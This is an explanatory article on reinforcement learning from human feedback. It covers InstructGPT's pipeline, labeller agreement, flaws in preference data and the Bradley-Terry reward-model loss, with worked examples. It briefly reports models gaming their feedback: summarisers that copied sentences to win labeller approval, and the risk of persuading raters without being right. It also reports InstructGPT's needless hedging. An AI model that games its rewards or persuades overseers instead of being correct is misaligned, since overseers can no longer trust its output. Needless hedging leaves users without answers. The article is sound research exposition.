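# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from ranked answers to AI judges and correctness checks

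## How feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The second model's scores then guide changes to the first model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that followed instructions. Since then, other language models and programs that check whether an answer is correct have taken over much of the judging.

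### What pretraining leaves out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Picking one, appending it and repeating produces a passage. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit a very large body of text from the web, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

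The mismatch gets worse with instructions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) opens its chapter on the subject with an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences and produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old". Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are plausible as predictions. A web page with one request of this kind may well be a list of such requests. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was guessing how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. Given the moon-landing request, InstructGPT began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

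GPT-3 probably already had the facts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the extra training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by careful prompting. The argument is based on how little computation the extra training used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), while the two later training runs that produced the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 and 60. Together, the later runs used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, which limits how much they could teach the model that was new.

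### Written demonstrations and their limits

The obvious remedy is to show the model what an answer looks like. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a range of prompts, and training continues on those. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the objective is still to predict the next token, as in pretraining, and only the text is different. The loss for each token of the written answer is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training lowers the total.

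This does much to turn a model that continues text into one that answers. But the loss measures only the probability the model gave to each word in the demonstration. If a demonstration contains the sentence "In 1969 two astronauts landed on the Moon", and the model gave "astronauts" a probability of 0.25 at that point, the loss for that word is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. The loss is the same whether the other 0.75 went to "people", which would have done just as well, or to "robots", which would have made the sentence false. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, criticizes imitation in general because its objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

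Ouyang and colleagues saw the same gap in practice. After one pass through the demonstrations, their models' loss on demonstrations kept back for testing began to rise, meaning that the models predicted the demonstrators' words less well. But people rated the models' answers higher with more training, so the team made sixteen passes in total.

One answer to the moon-landing prompt from Lambert's lecture starts "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and goes on about spacecraft and samples. Another starts "People built a special rocket to go to the moon." Both are fluent and true, but almost anyone can see that the second suits a six-year-old better. Pretraining contains no such judgement. A demonstration contains it only indirectly, because it gives the model one good answer to generalise from without marking the Apollo version, which the model might well write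 itself, as worse.

Demonstrations also have to come from someone who can do the task. Judging takes less skill because, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, a person can have an opinion about a result without knowing how to produce it.

### One prompt through the three steps

RLHF borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A response is one complete answer to a prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

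π(response | prompt) = π(token 1 | prompt) × π(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The reward is the number given to a response, and training adjusts the model to increase it. Here is how the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT applies to the moon-landing prompt.

**Demonstrations.** A labeller, one of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI, writes an explanation suitable for a child. Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, most with answers like this one to imitate, turns GPT-3 into a model that answers requests. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model for the rest of the procedure, and training measures how far the policy has drifted from it.

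**Reward model.** Next, the labellers rank responses instead of writing them. The model produces four to nine responses to the moon prompt, and a labeller puts them in order, placing the one about a special rocket above the one about the Apollo program. The team collected these rankings, called preference data, for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a separate model, the reward model. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that the labellers would tend to rank higher.

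**Reinforcement learning.** The policy, which starts as a copy of the supervised model, gets the moon prompt and writes a new response, which the reward model scores instead of a labeller. Suppose it scores 1.4, and the policy's responses to this prompt usually score about 0.9. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make this response somewhat more probable. A response scoring 0.2 would become less probable. The reward is the score minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. OpenAI ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

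A reward model scores the policy's responses in place of people because reinforcement learning uses far too many responses for people to score directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They estimated that systems of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having a person judge all of it would be prohibitively expensive. A reward model can score as many attempts as training requires, but it only approximates human judgment, which causes a good part of what goes wrong with RLHF.

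### From backflips to instructions

The idea is older than language models of this kind. TAMER, a system from 2008, learned a reward from people who scored an agent's actions, though on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The reward model learned from the answers while the policy was still training, so the contractors kept comparing clips of new behaviour.

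Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to check the result. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of these tasks, with people judging less than 1% of what the agent did. The more informative experiments used tasks with no existing score. In one, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons. In another, the agent learned to drive with the flow of traffic in a game. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, or to demonstrate one by controlling all the joints of a robot body, but a person can easily recognise a good backflip.

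*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter predecessor of GPT-3. Lambert counts this as the first RLHF on language models. That is fair for large pretrained models, but other groups had already used human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage. From 5,000 such choices, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

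Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 choices by labellers, the models were what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article but skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to a copy of the article's first three sentences. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers may have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The training did work in the sense that the models learned to produce what the labellers rewarded.

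*Learning to summarize from human feedback* returned to the task with larger models and produced the approach's first really persuasive result on language. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written summaries of the same posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The imitating model was copying the kind of text it was compared against, so a score somewhat below half is about what one would expect. Because a longer summary can hold more, the researchers also corrected for length, and a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model still won about 65% of comparisons.

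InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in. Ouyang and colleagues' best-known finding is that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of the feedback a little, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and a good deal of the gap must come from that. A fairer comparison is with the supervised model, which was trained on the demonstrations but not the rankings. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

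The gains were uneven. On tasks that required answers to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias. It also tended to hedge. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because their instructions asked labellers to reward admitting uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of a few dozen mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed guidelines written by OpenAI's researchers and judged answers to prompts sent by OpenAI's customers.

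### Source, form and algorithm

All of this work up to 2022 relied mainly on feedback about which outputs people prefer. Much of the feedback in use today instead indicates which output another model judges better, or whether an output is correct. Training on another model's comparisons is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Correctness feedback is possible where a program can check the result, by matching a final number or running code against tests. Training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

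People sometimes prefer an answer that a correctness check would reject. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might produce a tidy page of working that ends in 418. A hurried reader might prefer that to a bare 408, but it would fail a check against the right answer every time. The moon-landing prompt has no answer key. The date could be checked, but a correct date doesn't make the explanation good for a six-year-old.

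The source of a judgement, its form, and the algorithm that uses it to update the model's weights are independent of one another. People often confuse the three, and the name "RLHF" adds to the confusion because it specifies a source (humans) and a family of algorithms (reinforcement learning) but not the form of the judgement.

| Case | Source | Form | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari, Christiano and colleagues | contractors | better of two clips | TRPO for robots, A2C for Atari |
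| The same tasks with a simulated judge | the task's own hidden score | better of two clips | TRPO for robots, A2C for Atari |
| Story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | labellers | best of four | PPO |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | labellers | ranking of four to nine | PPO |
| Direct preference optimization, in Lambert's account | people or a language model | preferred and rejected response | a direct loss on the pair |
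| Mathematics with RLVR, in Lambert's account | a check of the final answer | pass or fail | the same kinds as in RLHF |

(TRPO and A2C are two older reinforcement-learning algorithms.) In the simulated-judge row, only the source of the feedback changed, while its form and the algorithm stayed the same. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know how much was lost by relying on real people, so they had a program answer the same comparisons by looking up which clip had earned more points. Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the algorithm instead. It takes the preference data that RLHF would use and adjusts the policy on each pair directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. A laboratory that has "replaced RLHF with DPO" may therefore still use human judges, or it may not.

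The confusion is understandable because certain sources of feedback usually come in certain forms. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores when asked for an absolute number, so human feedback mostly comes as comparisons. A check on a sum can only return right or wrong. But people can also give feedback in other forms. A person can accept or reject a single response without comparing it to another, and the contractors who ranked responses to train InstructGPT also scored responses from 1 to 7 when they evaluated the model.

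## What a human ranking records

A ranking orders responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Suppose a labeller places the special-rocket answer to the moon-landing prompt first, the Apollo answer second and an answer about gravity last. That ranking contains three comparisons: rocket over Apollo, Apollo over gravity, and rocket over gravity. The smallest ranking is a choice between two responses. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to pick the best of four, which gives a partial ranking because it doesn't order the other three.

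People can judge the same answers in other ways. A rating scores a single response on a fixed scale, such as 6 out of 7. A thumbs-up is a rating on a two-value scale. A critique describes in words what is good or bad about a response ("a six-year-old won't know what 'culminated' means"), and a demonstration is a response that the person writes themselves. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, sorts feedback by whether it expresses an order, an amount or something in language. Of these kinds of feedback, only a ranking depends on which other responses were shown. The Apollo answer ranks second here, but the same answer would rank first if the rocket answer were missing.

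### Why labellers rank

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate responses from 1 to 10, which should give more information than a ranking, but they ran into several problems. Two good labellers could put responses in much the same order but use different parts of the scale, so the team had to rescale the ratings before combining them. When many ratings fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a lazy worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted because labellers adjusted to the new responses as training changed the policy, so a 7 late in training did not mean what it had at the start.

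Ranking also saves reading, because someone who compares summaries has to read the article first and can then judge four summaries with little more effort than two.

The loss of information seems small, at least for the usual purpose. Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as numbers on artificial tasks where they knew the right scores. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* tested the same thing on HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which several annotators each gave a preference, a score and written comments. One annotator's preference alone held most of the information needed to predict which response the majority preferred, and the scores and comments added only a little. The test somewhat favours preferences, since the target was also a preference. The survey concludes that a comparison is not enough for other purposes, such as finding the step at which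 a chain of reasoning goes wrong.

### How OpenAI collected its rankings

Ouyang and colleagues chose the roughly 40 contractors whose preferences trained InstructGPT partly because they ranked responses the way OpenAI's researchers did. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several responses to the same prompt and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and for a score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, which they marked themselves. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

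About four-fifths of the 33,000 ranking prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the labellers wrote the rest. A labeller first rated each response separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. The labeller then ranked the responses. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the team dropped the ties before training.

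A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so a small team ranking responses to the 33,000 prompts could produce between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties. The pairs from one ranking are not separate opinions, because one person produced them all after reading the prompt once. If that person mistakenly ranks the worst of nine responses first, eight of the 36 pairs will be backwards.

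### How often people agree

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI did not screen and who produced none of the training data, surprisingly agreed more often, at 77.3%. One possible reason is that this group only took part in evaluations, where the responses often came from quite different models and may have been easier to tell apart.

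Ziegler and colleagues report agreement rates that look much worse. Two of the researchers, choosing the best of four, agreed only about 60% of the time. Researchers and contractors agreed between 38% and 46% of the time, but the paper gives two sets of figures. The main text reports 38% on cheerful story continuations and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. The appendix reports 44% and 38%, and gives the main text's figures as the rates of agreement among contractors.

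But two people guessing at random would agree half the time on a pair and a quarter of the time on a choice of four. The last column of this table shows where each group falls between chance and perfect agreement, assuming the InstructGPT figures refer to pairs.

| Who agreed with whom | Chance | Agreement | Distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT training labellers, Ouyang and colleagues | 50% | 72.6% | 45% |
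| InstructGPT held-out labellers, Ouyang and colleagues | 50% | 77.3% | 55% |
| Researchers, Ziegler and colleagues | 25% | about 60% | about 47% |
| Researchers and contractors, Ziegler and colleagues | 25% | 38–46% | 17–28% |

By this measure, the researchers in 2019 agreed about as well as OpenAI's labellers did three years later. Agreement had improved among the hired labellers, whom OpenAI had by then screened and could coach in a shared chat room.

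Disagreement of this size limits any model that learns from the data. Take a model that sees the prompt and two responses but not who is judging. The best it can do is to name the response that most labellers would prefer. If a share p of labellers prefer that response, and p is the same for every pair, two labellers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.726, p has to be about 0.84, so even a perfect model would match an individual labeller only 84% of the time. At the other extreme, if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 72.6%. Real data must lie between these extremes. InstructGPT's reward model matched its own labellers 72.4% of the time, so it predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

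If labellers make random mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out, and with enough comparisons the majority view shows through, although disagreement also affects how far apart the fitted scores end up. Collecting more data does not correct a bias that most labellers share. If most of them favour longer answers when they are tired, a larger dataset only records that habit more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the preferences of people who label distressing material for long stretches might shift in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove the shift. So far, no measurement shows that this happens.

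Inconsistent answers can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the annotators who answered least consistently. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random scatter should mostly cancel in an average, so a shift that large suggests the inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction. It could also reflect some other difference between them and the remaining annotators, since removing people changes who is in the pool as well as how carefully the annotators answer.

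Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Someone may choose for a good reason and then forget which unfamiliar text they chose, so the finding is a stronger argument against asking labellers to explain their choices afterwards than against relying on the choices themselves.

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller each, for cost reasons. With a single judgement, a careless click looks the same as a considered minority opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that much disagreement reflects real differences in what people value, so datasets should publish every annotator's judgement, including ties. HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, first published only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores.

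Ties may be common. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses MultiPref, a public dataset in which four annotators judged each comparison. With ties removed, 30,847 judgements remain on 10,461 comparisons. Four judgements per comparison would make 41,844, which suggests that about a quarter were ties. Dropping ties, as OpenAI did, makes it look as if people always had a preference.

### What the order leaves out

Two labellers can give identical rankings even if they disagree about how good the answers are. Both could rank the rocket answer first, the Apollo answer second and the gravity answer third. One might have rated them 7, 6 and 1, judging the first two good and the third useless. The other might have rated them 3, 2 and 1, judging none of them worth sending to a child.

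A ranking doesn't record how strong a preference is or whether all the options are bad. Suppose a labeller ranks three responses to 17 × 24 that give 418, 398 and 4,080. All three are wrong, but unless the labeller declares them tied, each of the three pairs that go into the training data will have a wrong answer as the preferred one. InstructGPT's labellers also rated the quality of each response from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned only from the order.

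A ranking also leaves out the labeller's reasons. A labeller may prefer the rocket answer because it is short, because it is cheerful or because a child would understand it, and the recorded pair is the same in each case. A model is likely to pick up whichever feature most often goes with the preferred response. Written comments would help. In HelpSteer3, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, the annotators' stated reasons were a good guide to how strongly they preferred one response, which the direction of the preference cannot show. The connection vanished when the analysts shuffled the reasons among annotators.

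Ziegler and colleagues reached a similar view by considering the labeller's task. Each of four summaries may have a different fault, such as inaccuracy or repetition, and the labeller has to decide which fault matters most. Honest people, including the researchers, do this inconsistently. The researchers suggest asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

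### When labellers cannot easily check

A ranking can only reflect what the labeller noticed in the time available. The "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues trained to summarise are an early example of the consequences. These models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. A model given the same training after first learning from human-written summaries copied only 6% and 30% of the time, respectively. Labellers preferred the copier's summaries to this model's in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news.

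The raters had a decent reason to prefer copied summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles from each model against the source. The copying model's summaries were accurate 26 times on Reddit posts and 29 times on news, compared with 11 and 20 times for the other model. Models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined sentences in ways that made them false.

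Labellers also preferred the copying model's summaries to those written by people, 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, and accuracy doesn't explain this as easily. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers took a shortcut by looking for copied sentences. That would explain the preference, but nobody watched the labellers do it. Part of the explanation may be that labellers saw posts cut to 500 tokens, and their instructions counted a summary as bad if it contained information missing from the text. The person who wrote the original summary knew the whole story and may well have included something from the part the labellers never saw.

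The evaluation could not settle the matter because the labellers who judged the finished models came from the same pool as those who supplied the training data. Any habits that affected their rankings also affected the test. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

Summaries are easier to judge because the labeller has the source text to check them against. With a medical or legal question, the labeller may have only how the answer sounds to go on. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites earlier work reporting that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, so a model could learn to persuade raters without being right.

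### Whose preferences they are

A labeller's ranking depends on the company's guidelines and a guess at what the writer of the prompt wanted, as well as the labeller's own taste. The labeller usually doesn't know where the answer will appear. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore have ranked a full answer to a dangerous request above a cautious one in training and below it in evaluation, without any change of opinion.

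Nineteen of the labellers answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. To see how much individual tastes mattered, the team divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the rankings of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The drop is small, but every group had passed the same screening test, which partly checked for agreement with the researchers, so the result is weak evidence about people who would have failed it.

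More recent reports suggest that company guidelines now play an even larger part. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media described Project Lily, in which OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, a reviewer sums up in one sentence what the user wanted and compares four responses. The reviewer then notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects, scores each from 1 to 7 and justifies the choice in writing. This recovers much of the information that a bare ranking loses, but reviewers apply OpenAI's standard. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists emojis, sycophancy, a patronising tone and claims to personal experience, such as "as a chef, I like to", among the things reviewers look out for. Reviewers flag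 obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. One complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

Annotators for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, by contrast, were told to rely solely on their own opinions and to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about 15,000 people in five countries took part. Both Community Alignment and Project Lily produce "human preferences", but a model trained on Community Alignment would learn what a varied group of people like, while one trained on Project Lily's rankings would learn how contractors apply a style guide.

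Few datasets show which annotator gave which judgement, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of people matters. *BA-DPO* describes MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, as one of the few public datasets that do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many preference judgements come from very small pools of people, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Opening a project to volunteers doesn't guarantee balance either. One project drew more than 13,000 contributors in 35 languages, but half of its data was in English.

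Some evidence suggests that group differences can be small. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements in which people chose between an action that showed a particular psychological trait and one that did not. The choices were consistent across nationality, age and gender. However, most participants lived in the United States or Britain, and the paper recommends including a wider range of cultures. This sample could easily miss the disagreements that matter most for a product used worldwide.

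### Labellers who use AI

Some labels may not record a human preference. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays Cox's report, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time". The rules forbid this, but they also forbid reviewers to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

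Workers gave New Scientist similar accounts, which HuffPost Greece summarises in *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. One said only the most careless get caught. All these accounts are anonymous recollections from a handful of people, and none includes a measured share of labels that came from a chatbot.

Agreement figures might not reveal the problem. Suppose one labeller in ten clicks at random and the rest agree with one another 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's did. Overall agreement would fall only to about 68%, which a manager could easily attribute to a batch of harder prompts. Chatbot use could raise agreement, because labellers who consult the same model will tend to give the same answer. A company that dismisses people for disagreeing with their colleagues might therefore keep the chatbot users and lose some of the people who were doing the work themselves.

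## The reward model: turning rankings into scores

The reward model has to score responses that no labeller has read, using what it learned from the rankings.

### A language model with a single output

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which reflects that token and everything before it. The final layer turns the hidden state into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and those values give the probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a single number, r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which the model takes in the prompt and response together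 and the new layer computes r from the hidden state of the last token, the only one that reflects the whole response.

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model from a version of GPT-3 that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Using the smaller size saved a lot of computation, and they found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

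### From a preference to a loss

No labeller gave these responses a target score, so training can't compare r with a right answer. It needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about which response a labeller will choose. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that

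P(a preferred to b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

If a has strength 3 and b has strength 1, people choose a three times out of four. The reward model's output can be negative and a strength can't, so the strength is set to e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_a) then gives

P(a preferred to b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)) = σ(r_a − r_b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the difference grows by one point, the odds that answer a is preferred grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

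As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For one comparison, this is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Some papers write the same quantity as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

| r_chosen − r_rejected | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
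| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The slope of this loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down by equal amounts, in proportion to 1 − P, the probability the model gave to the response the labeller rejected. The size of the slope for each score is 0.12 if the model predicted the labeller's choice with 88% confidence, and 0.88 if it was wrong with the same confidence.

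### Why only differences matter

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, because both depend only on the differences between scores. After training, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' written demonstrations averaged 0.

If one response to a prompt scores 1.4 and another scores 0.2, the reward model therefore predicts that about 77% of labellers would prefer the first. A score of 1.4 doesn't mean that the response is good, because the best of the responses a labeller saw can score high even if all of them were poor.

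Comparisons between prompts are even less certain. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss wouldn't change if every response to the moon-landing prompt gained 10 points and every response to 17 × 24 lost 10. The network uses the same weights for all prompts, which probably limits such shifts, but the preference data can't be used to tell whether a response scoring 1.4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.9 on another.

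### A ranking of four responses

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses to the moon-landing prompt in the order B, D, A, C, and the reward model currently gives them scores of 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.5. The ranking contains six pairs.

| Pair | Difference | Predicted chance | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over D | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| B over A | 1.1 | 75% | 0.287 | 0.25 |
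| B over C | 1.7 | 85% | 0.168 | 0.15 |
| D over A | 0.6 | 65% | 0.437 | 0.35 |
| D over C | 1.2 | 77% | 0.263 | 0.23 |
| A over C | 0.6 | 65% | 0.437 | 0.35 |

The mean loss is about 0.345. B wins all three of its pairs, so its pushes add up to +0.78. C loses all three and gets −0.74. D is pushed down by its loss to B and up by its wins over A and C, which totals +0.21. A's win over C cancels its loss to D, and its loss to B leaves −0.25. (Averaging over the six pairs divides each total by six.) The pushes sum to zero because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

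The model already ranked the four responses correctly, but training still spreads their scores further apart. Disagreement among labellers stops this. If the labeller had carelessly put C first, the pair "C over B" would have a loss of 1.87 and push both scores with a force of 0.85, far more than the 0.15 from the correct pair. When 73% of labellers prefer one response to another, the pushes from the majority and the minority balance at a difference of about 1 point. When labellers are unanimous, the loss keeps falling however far apart the scores move.

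Partly for this reason, developers usually train a reward model for only one pass through the data, which may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models with different settings, and eight of their eighteen best had made two passes.

### Keeping a ranking together

Each response in a ranking of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular responses instead of what made them better. With nine responses to a prompt, the model could train on each response eight times in that pass.

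They treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that the pairs contribute to the same weight update, and averaged the loss over them. The reward model then processes each of the nine responses once and uses the nine scores to compute all 36 losses. This took much less computation and improved accuracy on comparisons held out for testing. The averaging also stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as one with 6.

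Even so, the pairwise loss treats the six pairs in a ranking of four as if they were separate opinions. The Plackett-Luce model instead assigns a probability to the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the labeller picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on, with the chance of each pick proportional to e^r. For the ranking B, D, A, C, the values of e^r are 3.32, 2.01, 1.11 and 0.61, which gives

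P(B, D, A, C) = 3.32/7.05 × 2.01/3.73 × 1.11/1.71 ≈ 0.47 × 0.54 × 0.65 ≈ 0.16

Four responses can be ranked in 24 possible orders, so random guessing would give each order a probability of about 0.04. The loss is −log(0.16), or about 1.8. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Starling-RM-34B, trained with a loss of this kind, came first on *RewardBench*, a leaderboard for reward models that the Allen Institute for AI opened in 2024. It was also built on a large language model, so its rank is weak evidence of how well the loss itself works.

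Another variation accounts for how strongly a labeller preferred one response. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before applying σ. In the textbook's example, a labeller rates the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. A score difference of 2 would normally give a loss of 0.13, but the margin raises it to 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits.

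### What 72% accuracy means

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the labeller's preferred response the higher score. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose rankings they had trained on and 69.6% on a group left out of training. By comparison, labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

How good 72.4% accuracy is depends on how labellers' disagreements are spread across the pairs. If every pair splits labellers 84 to 16, a model with that accuracy picks the majority's choice on only about 83% of pairs. The same calculation gives 79% for the group left out of training. But if labellers are unanimous on just over 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model could exceed 72.6% accuracy, and the reward model is already close to that limit. Telling these cases apart requires several judgements of each pair, and most of OpenAI's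 comparisons had only one.

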